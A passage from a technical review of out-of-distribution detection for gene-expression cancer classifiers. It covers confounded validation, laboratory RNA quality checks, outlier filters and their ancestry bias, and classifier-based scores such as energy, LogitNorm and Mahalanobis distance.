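4. Repeat for targets from 97.5% to 99.0% and average the shortfall, t − A(u(t)).

The average target accuracy was 98.25%. Accepted predictions fell short of their targets by an average of 9.24 percentage points with the plain network and 4.28 with the constrained one, so they were right about 89% and 94% of the time. A laboratory expecting fewer than 2 errors per 100 reported results would have had about 11 with the plain network or 6 with the constrained one.

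This result is more useful to a clinic than the retention curve, but it doesn't show how many patients get an answer. A model could achieve a small shortfall by rejecting almost every shifted sample, and the models with better calibration were also more uncertain overall. A fair comparison would report both the ADP and the share of samples accepted. The measure also requires shifted samples with known diagnoses, and its value could differ for another shift.

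### Forty acral melanomas

Predictions for the unseen types were usually, but not always, more uncertain. The shifted data included 40 acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, on the soles and under the nails. All four models labelled all 40 as cutaneous melanoma, the ordinary melanoma of the skin, and their median uncertainty was lower for these samples than for any other unseen type.

The study did not count this as evidence of "silent catastrophic failure", its term for an extremely confident wrong answer on a sample far from the training data. Most of the confident errors had a biological explanation. The models labelled all three fibrolamellar carcinomas, a rare liver cancer, as the common liver cancer. Predictions for pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours had low uncertainty only when the models classified the tumours as pancreatic adenocarcinoma, a different cancer of the same organ.

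Whether such an answer is a failure depends on what the doctor does with it. If the doctor wants to know where a metastasis came from, "melanoma" is right for the 40 patients, and flagging them would only cause delay. If the answer guides treatment, the label may mislead, since acral melanomas less often carry the *BRAF* mutation that several melanoma drugs target, and they tend to respond less well to immunotherapy. The pancreatic error is more serious, even though it has a biological explanation. Neuroendocrine tumours often grow slowly and need different drugs, so a confident report of adenocarcinoma could lead to the wrong chemotherapy and a far too pessimistic prognosis.

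The models differed in their uncertainty on some of these cases. Median entropy for the fibrolamellar carcinomas was 0.1 with the plain network, 0.29 with the dropout network, 1.5 with the ensemble and 1.8 with the constrained network. An entropy threshold could have caught these tumours with the ensemble or the constrained network, although there were only three samples. No model was uncertain about the acral melanomas.

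### Cross-validation with confounded handling

In the simulation by Soneson and colleagues, cross-validation gave an error of zero even though there was no signal, because each group had its own batch. Huang et al. (2018) studied a less extreme case with real tumours and handling effects in *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*.

The data came from 96 endometrial and 96 ovarian cancers, measured with arrays for microRNAs, short RNAs that regulate other genes. The laboratory had measured every tumour twice. The first time, one technician handled all the arrays in a single run, with the tumours assigned to arrays at random. The second time, two technicians worked in several batches and took the tumours in the order of collection. The difference between a tumour's two measurements estimates the handling effect of its second array, so the researchers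 could add any of these effects to any tumour's clean profile from the first run.

In the training data, 90% of the first technician's arrays were used for endometrial cancers and 90% of the second technician's for ovarian cancers. The test data were clean profiles of other tumours. The researchers also halved the expression differences between the two cancers to imitate the weaker signals of a typical study.

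Normalising the training data can reduce the error caused by handling effects, but it can also make a classifier less accurate when those effects had done it no harm. One classifier assigned each tumour to the cancer with the nearer average profile. Its median error on the test data was 20.3% after training on clean profiles and 25.0% after training on profiles confounded by handling effects. Normalisation lowered the latter to between 20.3% and 23.4%, depending on the method. The lasso had a median error of 17.2% with or without the handling effects, and normalisation raised it to between 20.3% and 21.9%.

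Cross-validation gave a lower error than the independent test with all three normalisation methods. Confounding produces this optimism because the same two technicians handled both the training samples and those in each held-out part (fold). A model that only recognised the technician would be right for 90% of the samples in both. Its 10% error would be about half of what the classifier achieved on data without handling effects, where the same model would be guessing.

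Normalisation does not remove this problem. Huang et al. suggest that it removes too much variation from the training data, so that the held-out folds resemble the training folds more than new samples do. In their earlier work, cross-validation was not overly optimistic on the uniformly handled data, so the optimism comes from the confounded design rather than from cross-validation itself.

Developers can keep all samples from a batch in the same fold, so that no model is tested on a batch it was trained on. This helps when each batch contains reasonable numbers of both classes. But here, holding out one technician's samples would leave about 58 tumours of one type and 6 of the other for training.

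### Training in one study and testing in another

In cross-study validation, researchers take several studies of the same disease, train a model in each, and test it in every other one. With S studies, this gives a table Z, where Z_ij is the performance in study j of a model trained in study i, and the diagonal holds the ordinary cross-validation results. Leave-one-cohort-out validation trains on all the cohorts but one and tests on the one left out. It is closer to how a developer would build the final model, but it gives only one result per cohort and so shows less about which cohorts resemble each other.

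The invented AUROCs below are for two microarray studies, A and B, and two sequencing studies, C and D.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The average is 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.68 across the twelve tests in other studies, but no single test scores near 0.68. Models score about 0.80 when tested on their own platform and about 0.61 on the other platform. *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) presents a statistical method for finding groups of studies like these. It resamples the data to allow for chance and groups studies whose rows and columns of results are alike. The groups can help identify a cause, such as the platform.

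How much accuracy a model loses on a new study also depends on how many studies it was trained on. *Measuring the effect of inter-study variability* compares accuracy under random cross-validation with accuracy when a whole study is left out, and the gap narrows as more studies enter the training data. A wide gap therefore suggests that the training data do not yet cover the variation between studies.

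The cause of the gap is harder to identify. In *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy*, Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018) simulated collections of studies modelled on public microarray, RNA sequencing and microbiome data. They varied three things between studies: the mix of clinical characteristics such as disease stage, the correlations between genes, and the true relation of the outcome to gene expression and clinical factors. The first two are changes in the inputs, and the third is concept shift. Batch effects, a change of platform or a different share of tumour cells could all alter the correlations between genes.

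Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was lower across studies than within them. Differences in clinical mix and gene covariance explained very little of the loss. Most of the gap disappeared when the simulation gave every study the same true relation between gene expression and outcome. The pattern held for several diseases and kinds of data. The researchers conclude that the differences easiest to identify may not be the ones that reduce accuracy most, and they suspect unmeasured confounding.

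This limits OOD detection from profiles, which misses a pure concept shift. But the simulation results may not generalise far. The simulated "true" relations presumably came from fitting models to the real studies, and if those studies were small, some of the differences between the relations could be estimation error. The simulations also varied how genes vary together, which does not reproduce every technical shift, such as a new platform that raises the readings of certain genes by a constant amount. Finally, they concerned health outcomes, which depend on treatment, follow-up and other things that differ between hospitals. A liver tumour's profile probably has a more stable relation to the label "liver" than to survival, so input shifts may matter more for a classifier of tumour types.

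### Averages that hide weak subgroups

Pooled accuracy weights each group by its number of patients, so rare groups hardly affect it. The study by MacDonald and colleagues held out 1,434 tumours of 32 types, an average of about 45 each. If a type had only 10 held-out samples and the model got them all wrong, overall accuracy would fall by 0.7 points. Reporting each type separately would expose such a failure, but milder failures would be hard to confirm. If the model got 7 of the 10 right, its true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

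Another problem with AUROC is that it compares patients from different groups with each other. For example, two cancer types might have 100 patients each, with a mutation that occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. A model that detects only the cancer type gives everyone in the first group the same high score and everyone in the second the same low score. A random patient with the mutation then scores higher than a random patient without it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the two tie 32% of the time. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the AUROC within each cancer type is 0.5.

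Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in TCGA in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* Their models used microscope images of tumour slides rather than gene expression, but the arithmetic is the same. When they compared only patients with the same cancer type, AUROC fell by 0.24 for the number of mutations in the tumour, by 0.08 for the patient's age and by 0.06 for mutation of the gene *TP53*.

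Cancer type explained 34% of the variation in *TP53* status, about as much as in the invented example (36%), yet the fall was small. A strong association between label and cancer type gives a model a possible shortcut, but the researchers had to compare patients within each type to measure how much the model used it. Falls were similar when they compared only patients from the same hospital. Since different hospitals contributed different cancers to TCGA, the data cannot fully separate the effects of cancer type and hospital.

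Doctors usually know the cancer type already, so they need to know how accurate a model is within that type. Similarly, in drug-response prediction, a correlation pooled over all drugs can be high only because some drugs are more toxic than others.

### One outside cohort may not be enough

External validation, a commonly suggested remedy, tests the finished model on patients from another hospital. It is much better than cross-validation, and it exposed the weakness of the platelet classifier, but a good result may only mean that the two hospitals were alike.

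Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using data from patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Their models predicted recurrence within five years from clinical data, such as the number and size of the metastases, and did not use gene expression. The researchers trained models on each hospital's patients and tested them on those from the other hospitals. They measured calibration by the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk.

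For models trained on patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital who had surgery alone, the gap was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. After five years, 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without recurrence, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. Predicting the Johns Hopkins average for everyone in Graz would give an error of 0.40, so the difference in overall risk could account for most of the gap. A developer who validated the models only in Rotterdam would have had an independent cohort of 1,058 patients, by far the largest in the study, and still have missed the large gap in Graz.

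Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration was worse when the distributions of patients and outcomes differed more, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Each hospital appears in several pairs, so there are fewer independent observations than pairs.

Even a cohort that looks very different from the training data may not test the model's weak point. For a linear model with score s = w·x, adding a shift d to every profile changes the score by w·d. If w·d is zero, the predictions stay the same however large the shift is. For example, suppose a blood test for cancer adds the readings of two genes. Gene A responds to cancer, and gene B responds to a long wait before processing. In the training hospital, the samples from cancer patients happened to wait longer.

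- One outside hospital has the same habit but uses another sequencing machine, which raises the reading of gene C by 10 units. The model ignores gene C and performs as well as before, although an OOD detector might flag every sample.
- Another outside hospital uses the original machine but lets every sample wait. Gene B is now high in healthy people too, and the model tells many of them that they may have cancer.

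Steiner and colleagues tested this in a simulation, where they knew the true source of each signal. They generated artificial patients with two kinds of measurement, representing slide images and gene expression. Each measurement combined biology common to both kinds, biology specific to its own kind, and a batch effect. In the confounded runs, the label depended on the batch effect. They then used DECAT, their diagnostic framework, to check whether the part of the data that predicted the label stayed stable between two outside cohorts.

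When the cohorts differed along the direction of the batch effect, DECAT identified between 23% and 83% of the confounded cases with a moderate or strong signal, depending on the model that encoded the data. Detection fell to 4–5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone, when the cohorts differed at right angles to the batch effect. In that case, DECAT did worst with models that did not separate the common biology from the rest, mistaking the confounded signal for common biology 72% of the time, compared with 22% when the cohorts differed along the batch effect.

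The simulation used simple linear mixtures, so its percentages will not carry over to real tumours, but the geometry does not depend on those percentages. A confounder does no harm in a cohort where it stays the same, so testing on that cohort cannot reveal it.

This makes the choice of outside patients more important than their number. In the TCGA data, Steiner and colleagues filled one test cohort with patients whose tumours had very many mutations. About 50 such patients were enough to reveal the confounding with cancer type reliably, as long as the two comparison cohorts stayed large. Those 50 had to be selected from a pool of 150 to 200, but selecting them guaranteed a relevant shift, which a hospital chosen for convenience may not provide. For the platelet classifier, whose Boston samples all came from women with cancer, a few dozen samples from healthy women in Boston would have been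 a better test than hundreds from another hospital with the same imbalance.

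## Quality checks on the sample before the model runs

Laboratories reject many poor samples before the model runs. They first check the RNA and the tissue, then compare the finished gene-expression profile with earlier ones. These checks can find damaged samples, but an undamaged sample may still come from a kind of patient missing from the training data.

### Is the RNA intact?

The RNA integrity number (RIN) runs from 1 for fully degraded RNA to 10 for intact RNA. An instrument separates the RNA molecules by length and records the amount of each length. Intact RNA gives two tall peaks from ribosomal RNA, called 28S and 18S. As the RNA breaks down, these peaks shrink and short fragments accumulate. Schroeder, Mueller and colleagues (2006), in *The RIN*, trained a neural network to convert these recordings into a score, using 1,208 samples sorted into ten grades.

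The RNA integrity number (RIN) depends mostly on ribosomal RNA, whereas expression models mostly use messenger RNA. There is also no agreed minimum RIN. *Sequencing Degraded RNA Addressed by 3' Tag Counting* says that samples usually need a RIN above 7 or 8, while Gallego Romero, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *RNA-seq*, cite proposed limits from 3.95 to 8.

Tissue preserved in formalin has a low RIN because fixation fragments all the RNA, including the ribosomal RNA behind the two peaks. Many fragments may still be long enough to sequence, so laboratories use DV200, the percentage of RNA fragments longer than 200 bases. RIN and DV200 can rank samples differently, as they did for the kidney-cancer biopsies in *Transcriptome Sequencing (RNAseq) Enables Utilization of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Biopsies*. Formalin-fixed samples had a lower mean RIN than samples kept in a preservative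 solution (2.5 against 5.7) but a higher mean DV200 (75% against 61%).

The sequencing company Illumina advises against using samples with a DV200 below 30%, according to *Robustness of RNA sequencing on older formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue*. In *Novel transcriptomic alterations in poorly differentiated endometrial carcinomas*, 20 of 96 archived tumours fell below this threshold. OncoPrism-HNSCC, which predicts whether immunotherapy will control a head and neck cancer, requires a DV200 of only 24% (Hiken, Earls and colleagues, 2025, *Analytical performance of OncoPrism-HNSCC*). Even that may exclude usable samples, since *Reliable RNA-seq analysis from FFPE specimens* describes two samples with DV200 values of 14% and 20% that still gave readings for a substantial number of genes.

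### Reads, control genes and tumour content

After sequencing, software counts the reads (the sequenced fragments), the reads that match known genes, and the genes with detectable activity. Liu, Bhagwate and colleagues (2022), in *Quality control recommendations for RNASeq using FFPE samples*, rejected preserved breast biopsies with fewer than 25 million reads matching known genes or fewer than 11,400 detected genes. The final data set included 62 of the 130 biopsies. OncoPrism requires only 800,000 unique reads in total because it sequences a piece near one end of each RNA instead of the whole length. A threshold set for one method can therefore be useless for the other.

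Tests based on RT-PCR usually include a control gene that should be active in every sample. The machine roughly doubles the DNA in each cycle and records the cycle at which the signal becomes detectable (Ct). A 90-gene test of tumour origin excludes samples whose control gene has a Ct above 38, according to *Clinical application of 90-gene expression test*. A sample with a Ct of 38 started with about a thousandth as much of the control gene's RNA as one with a Ct of 28, since ten doublings multiply the amount by 1,024. The laboratory also runs a tube without any sample, in which a signal before cycle 38 indicates contamination.

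Requirements for tumour content also vary. The Tumor Origin test accepts 20% tumour cells, but the minimum is 40% for DecisionDx-SCC, a test of metastasis risk in skin cancer (*Analytical validity of DecisionDx-SCC*), and 60% for the 90-gene test (*Clinical validation of a 90-gene expression test*). *Robustness of biomarker determination in breast cancer by RT-qPCR* compares readings before and after researchers cut away the tissue surrounding the tumour. Seven of 60 readings changed by more than the normal variation between repeat measurements, mostly in very small tumours.

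### Extra checks for single cells

In single-cell data, each barcode should belong to one intact cell. A barcode with very few detected genes may come from a droplet that contained only stray RNA, so analysts often set a minimum of a few hundred genes per barcode.

A high share of mitochondrial RNA suggests a torn cell, because cytoplasmic RNA leaks out more easily than whole mitochondria do. Suppose a cell has 500 mitochondrial RNAs among 10,000, or 5%. If it loses 80% of the other 9,500, the mitochondrial share rises to 500/2,400, or 21%. But heart muscle cells naturally have many mitochondria, and neutrophils contain little RNA, so using one threshold for all tissues would remove healthy cells.

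A doublet is two cells that received the same barcode. Detection software adds up random pairs of measured profiles to create artificial doublets, then flags real barcodes that resemble them. This works fairly well for a T cell paired with a B cell. The software can miss two T cells, because together they look much like one large T cell, and it can wrongly flag a single cell that is changing from one type to another.

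### Comparing a profile with earlier samples

Liu and colleagues also computed each sample's rank correlation with every other sample in the cohort, and rejected samples whose median correlation was below 0.75. Most samples scored between 0.8 and 0.9. They chose the cut-off using 11 biopsies they had sequenced twice, because repeats with lower correlations tended to differ on more genes.

Principal components are the directions in which the training profiles vary most. If t_k is a new sample's position along component k, measured from the training average, and λ_k is the variance of the training samples along it, the squared distance over the first K components is

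D² = Σ t_k² / λ_k.

A sample can have a small D² and still be unusual in the directions that the K components leave out, so it helps to measure the remainder as well. (Some detectors compute similar distances inside a trained network.)

The choice of K matters in practice. *Systems And Methods For Automating Rna Expression Calls* (Bell, Drews and Igartua, 2021), a patent application by Tempus, describes a change in laboratory production that appeared in the third component and a new batch of capture probes that appeared in the eighth, so a plot of the first two components would have missed both.

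Their method compares a whole batch with earlier samples matched for features such as cancer type and tumour purity. This can reveal shifts too small to detect in one patient. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation is unremarkable in a single sample, but between the averages of two groups of 100 it is 3.5 times the standard error (0.5/√(2/100)). Matching by cancer type is harder for the Tumor Origin test, because the test is used to find the cancer type.

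### Counting genes with unusual readings

Another check counts the genes with readings far outside their usual range. A simple z-score cut-off flags too many, because if 10,000 genes followed a normal distribution, about 455 would lie more than two standard deviations from their means by chance. *How Machine Learning and Statistical Models Advance Molecular Diagnostics of Rare Disorders* describes a study in which this cut-off flagged a median of 343 genes per sample.

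Brechtmann, Mertes and colleagues (2018), in *OUTRIDER*, developed a stricter method to find the faulty gene in patients with rare inherited diseases. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each profile into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. For the count k_ij of gene j in sample i, the method works as follows:

1. Remove genes with little or no activity across the cohort, and estimate a size factor s_i for each sample's sequencing depth.
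2. Compute log[(k_ij + 1)/s_i] and subtract the gene's average. Call the resulting list for the sample x_i.
3. Compress the list to q numbers, h_i = x_i W_e, and reconstruct it as y_i = h_i W_d + b. The expected count is c_ij = s_i exp(y_ij).
4. Fit a negative binomial distribution to each gene, with mean c_ij and variance c_ij + c_ij²/θ_j. A small θ_j means that the gene varies widely.
5. Calculate the probability of a count at least as extreme as k_ij, correct for testing thousands of genes, and call the gene an outlier at a false discovery rate below 5%.
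6. Flag the sample if more than 0.5% of its expressed genes are outliers.

Suppose a gene's average count is 150, but its expected count in one sample, based on the other genes in that sample, is 400. With θ_j = 25, the standard deviation is √(400 + 400²/25) ≈ 82. A count of 80 is about four standard deviations below the expected count, although it would look ordinary compared with the cohort average.

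To choose q, the researchers corrupted 1% of the counts and kept the value of q that best recovered them. This gave q = 45 for 249 skin samples from GTEx, a public collection of normal tissues. (Since version 1.26.2, the *OUTRIDER* software has set q with a different algorithm.)

Across all GTEx tissues, the method flagged 9 of 8,166 samples. Replacing the autoencoder with principal components raised this to 18, and replacing it with PEER, another correction method, raised it to 214. Brechtmann and colleagues take the low number as a sign that the autoencoder describes normal variation better. It could also be a weakness for OOD detection, because the autoencoder learns from the same cohort it checks and can learn a handling fault as normal variation if many samples share it. The method also needs about 50–60 samples, and the researchers had not established whether it could combine samples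 from different sequencing platforms.

Any such count depends on the comparison samples. Vivian, Eizenga and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Framework for Detecting Gene Expression Outliers in Individual Samples*, compare a single tumour with a mixture of normal tissues, using weights set by the model. When they removed the matching tissue, the model usually shifted the weight to similar tissues, and the genes' outlier scores became slightly less extreme.

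### What happens when researchers damage samples on purpose

Gallego Romero and colleagues left immune cells from blood at room temperature for up to 84 hours. The mean RNA integrity number (RIN) fell from 9.3 to 7.9 after 12 hours, still high enough to pass many laboratories' thresholds, and to 3.8 by the end. In the three people with usable data, 4% of genes had changed in measured activity after 12 hours and 71% after 84 hours. After longer storage, samples resembled other samples with similar damage more than they resembled fresher samples from the same person.

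Ordinary normalisation did not remove the effect, because 61% of the genes tested decayed significantly faster or slower than average. Counting detected genes would not have helped much either, since nearly all the genes measurable at the start were still detectable at the end. Some of the change may also have come from living cells reacting to storage. In *Investigation of Variation in Gene Expression Profiling of Human Blood*, researchers ruled out such a reaction by heating already extracted RNA. RIN explained only 2.1% of the variation in expression there, although the damage was milder (RIN fell from 8.9 to 6.5) and they used microarrays.

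Hiken and colleagues tested whether such damage changes a prediction by heating RNA from four tumours with magnesium, which breaks the RNA into fragments. They also varied the amount of RNA and added DNA as a contaminant. OncoPrism places patients in a low, medium or high group, and the table shows how often a sample stayed in the same group.

| Test | Range | Same group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | No deliberate change | 40 of 42 (95%) |
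| Fragmentation | DV200 from 76% to 12% | 50 of 54 (93%) |
| Amount of RNA | 10 to 80 ng | 68 of 72 (94%) |
| Added DNA | 0 to 30% | 59 of 60 (98%) |

Fragmenting the RNA changed a tumour's group about as often as repeating the test did, even at DV200 values that the laboratory would normally reject. This is encouraging for OncoPrism, but four tumours are too few to rule out a modest effect, and heating does not reproduce years of storage in paraffin. A test that reads the full length of each RNA might do worse.

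*Analytical Verification Performance of Afirma Genomic Sequencing Classifier* (Hao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar tolerance in dilution experiments on a test that helps patients with thyroid nodules avoid unnecessary surgery. The classifier still called a malignant sample malignant when 80% of the RNA came from benign tissue, or 75% from blood.

They also mixed a benign thyroid sample with increasing amounts of blood, and the classifier called it benign at every step, including 100% blood. If a needle missed a cancer and drew only blood, the classifier could therefore give a false benign result unless another check caught the mistake.

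Prediction errors stayed rare over a wide range of RNA quality, but each study's result applies to one classifier and a handful of samples. Neither study gives a general curve of prediction error against RNA quality.

### A clean sample of an unseen tumour type

Suppose a hospital sends a fresh biopsy of a rare tumour type that was absent from the model's training data. The RNA integrity number (RIN) is 9, tumour cells make up 80% of the tissue, and sequencing produces plenty of reads. The sample passes every laboratory check because none of them depends on the tumour type.

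The profile may pass as well. Suppose an ordinary tumour has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the reference samples, and the rare type differs from them in 200 of 10,000 genes. If the ranks of those 200 genes are unrelated to their ranks in the reference samples, the correlation falls to about 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.83, well above 0.75. The distance in principal components may also be small, because genes that barely varied in training contribute little to the leading components.

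An outlier count is more likely to flag the rare tumour, since 200 outlier genes would be far above the 0.5% limit of 50. It is less likely to work if the reference cohort covers many cancers. A gene that is very active in one known cancer and silent in the others has a wide normal range, so a high reading in the rare tumour may not count as an outlier.

If a sample passes quality control but its tumour type is not one the classifier covers, the classifier will still name a known type. The 90-gene test gives similarity scores for 21 tumour types that always add up to 100, and the Tissue of Origin Test in *Gene expression profiles help identify the Tissue of Origin* does the same for 15 tissues. The 90-gene test was right for 94.4% of 1,417 samples that had passed quality control, but all of those samples belonged to its 21 types.

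### A sound sample from an under-represented ancestry

An outlier filter can also remove samples that have no technical fault. Hölzlwimmer, Lindner and colleagues, in *Aberrant gene expression prediction across human tissues*, ran OUTRIDER on 11,215 GTEx samples and removed those with more than 20 outlier genes. They note that a high count may result from low sequencing depth or from an ancestry under-represented in the cohort. More than 85% of the people in GTEx are of European descent.

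Suppose each of 150 genes has a harmless inherited variant that lowers its activity. In one population, 20% of people carry each variant, and almost nobody elsewhere does. A person from that population has about 30 genes with low activity. If 5 of the 100 people in the reference cohort come from the same population, each variant has about one carrier in the cohort, so the low readings look like outliers and the filter removes the sample even though its RNA is sound. If 50 of the 100 came from that population, each variant would have about ten carriers, and the fitted range for each gene would be wider.

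Whether a sample passes also depends on an adjustable limit. With 17,065 expressed genes, as in the GTEx skin data, Brechtmann and colleagues' limit of 0.5% allows 85 outliers, so the same person would pass. Hölzlwimmer and colleagues chose their limit because it helped simple models predict outliers in new data, which is a different aim from identifying unusable samples.

Automatic removal makes the problem worse, because the next reference cohort will contain even fewer people of that ancestry. A laboratory can instead check whether the RNA measures and sequencing depth are normal. It can also test a second sample from the same person, because an inherited variant should appear again but a handling fault may not. Adding reference samples from the missing population would address the cause of the problem.

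## Detection from one classifier's outputs and internal features

A clean biopsy of an unseen tumour type can pass every quality check, so researchers also look for warning signs in the classifier itself. A neural network turns a gene-expression profile into an embedding (the shorter list of numbers in one of its inner layers), then into logits and finally into probabilities. Researchers have built OOD scores from all three, and most of these scores work on an already trained classifier.

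### Rejecting a sample on its class probabilities

Benso, Di Carlo and Politano (*Gene Expression Classifiers and Out-Of-Class Samples Detection*, 2009) tested the simplest score, the highest class probability, on microarray data. They trained seven kinds of classifier on eight diseases and healthy blood, with about 10 samples of each, and then added samples from six classes that were not in the training data.

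For several classifiers, the highest probability was useless. A support vector machine gave 0.16 to a sample it should have accepted and 0.18 to one it should have rejected. A random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, did better. Its top class usually led the runner-up by about 0.8 for known classes and by only about 0.1 for unseen ones. Benso and colleagues therefore used both the highest probability and the lead:

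1. Reject the sample if no class reaches a lower threshold.
2. Accept the top class if its probability exceeds an upper threshold.
3. In between, accept the top class if it leads the second by a set margin. If it does not, reject the sample when the second class is below the lower threshold, and otherwise report the result as uncertain.

The random forest used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and a margin of 0.6. A sample with a probability of 0.75 for its top class would pass if the second class had 0.10, but not if it had 0.20.

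| Classifier | Known classes accepted | Unseen classes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-graph method | 94% | 95% |
| Random forest | 83% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77% | 66% |
| Neural network | 80% | 43% |

The other three classifiers gave known and unseen classes such similar probabilities that no threshold could usefully separate them. The results in the table are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same samples they reported results on, including the unseen classes. The arrays measured between 9,000 and 45,000 genes, so some of the separation between known and unseen classes may have come from technical differences between arrays.

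### False positive rate at 95% true positive rate

A laboratory has to choose one threshold, so it needs the error rates at that threshold as well as the AUROC. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of in-distribution samples that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD samples. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 samples, of which 20 are OOD, and the threshold catches 19 of them. At a false positive rate of 7%, the detector also flags about 69 of the 980 in-distribution samples, so about one in five flagged samples is OOD. At 47%, it flags about 461 in-distribution samples, which few laboratories could review in full.

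Many papers on images define the measure the other way round. They set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, then report the share of OOD images that also pass. A result of 33% means that the detector misses a third of the OOD images and wrongly flags 5% of the in-distribution ones. Developers can set this threshold without OOD samples. The two versions usually give different numbers for the same detector, so their results are not directly comparable.

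### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

E(x) = −T log [exp(a₁/T) + … + exp(a_K/T)].

Here a₁, …, a_K are the logits, and the temperature T is a constant, usually 1. A higher energy means a more unusual sample.

| Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
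| 10, 3, 3 | 0.998 | −10.002 |
| 3, −4, −4 | 0.998 | −3.002 |

The two samples differ by 7 in every logit. A detector based on probability cannot tell them apart, but one based on energy would rank the second as much more unusual. With T = 1, the two scores are related by

log(highest probability) = E(x) + highest logit.

When one class dominates, the energy is therefore close to minus its logit.

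Training gives some reason to expect lower energies for familiar samples. Suppose the network gives a training sample probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. A small training step changes the logits in proportion to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The energy changes in proportion to −(0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.14, so it falls.

This argument doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar sample will have a high energy. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both samples in the table. Energy can also fail in the same way as probability. When the logits in the earlier linear model example double from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, the energy falls from −4.07 to −8.00, so the more extreme profile looks more ordinary.

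Liu, Owens and colleagues tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using six other image collections as OOD data. With 5% false alarms, the highest class probability missed 51% of the OOD images on average, and the energy score missed 33%. The improvement was much smaller when measured by AUROC, which rose from 0.909 to 0.919 on average and fell from 0.885 to 0.852 for images of textures.

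The ranking of methods also depends on the data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) list results for both the energy score and Mahalanobis distance, a score computed from embeddings, in *energy ood*, the code repository for the energy score. The energy score missed fewer OOD images than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 (33% against 37%), but many more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (74% against 55%).

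Some software returns −E(x) instead of E(x), so anyone using energy scores should check the sign. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the right formula but wrongly describes OOD inputs as having lower energy. A detector built on that description would flag the samples most like the training data. In *Energy-based Modelling for Single-cell Data Annotation*, Liu, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) applied energy-based models to gene-expression data to label cells and detect cell types absent from training.

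### Training with LogitNorm

Another approach changes the training so that probabilities become more informative. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces overconfidence to the size of the logits. Once a network classifies a training sample correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all the logits. Doubling logits of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 without changing the predicted class. In the paper's experiments, the logits kept growing during training, for OOD images as well as familiar ones.

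LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length, ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + a_K²), before computing the loss:

loss = −log { exp[a_y/(τ‖a‖)] / Σ exp[a_k/(τ‖a‖)] }.

Here y is the correct class and τ is a constant that the developer chooses. Doubling every logit also doubles ‖a‖, so the loss does not change, and the network can lower it only by changing the relative sizes of the logits. τ has to be small because with ten classes and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

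LogitNorm changes how the network is trained but still uses the highest predicted probability as the detection score. With 5% of in-distribution images falsely flagged, the share of OOD images missed fell from 50% to 16% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 80% to 58% for those trained on CIFAR-100. In the hardest case, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on photographs of places, it fell only from 81% to 80%. All of these results are for images. LogitNorm also requires training a new network, so a laboratory with an approved test would have to validate the test again.

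### Mahalanobis distance

Two samples can have similar logits but very different embeddings, because the last layer keeps only what separates the known classes. Distance scores therefore compare embeddings directly. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to the inner layers of neural networks. A common version, which Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use, is (up to a constant factor)

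D²(x) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where z is the sample's embedding and μ_k is the average embedding of class k. The covariance matrix C describes how the numbers in the embedding vary together around their class averages.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A sample that is 2 above its class average in both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 4.2, which is unremarkable. A sample that is 2 above in one and 2 below in the other has D² = 80, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together. Both samples are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

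The covariance matrix C is hard to estimate because an embedding of 500 numbers has 125,250 distinct variances and covariances. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and a developer has 832 training samples in about 60 classes, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances ranging from about 0.04 to 3.3. Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, so it inflates squared deviations about 25-fold in some directions by chance.

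In this example the training samples have an average D² of about 460, but new samples from the same distribution average more than 1,400. A threshold set on the training samples would therefore flag almost every new patient. A threshold set on held-out samples avoids that error, although the noise can still hide a real difference.

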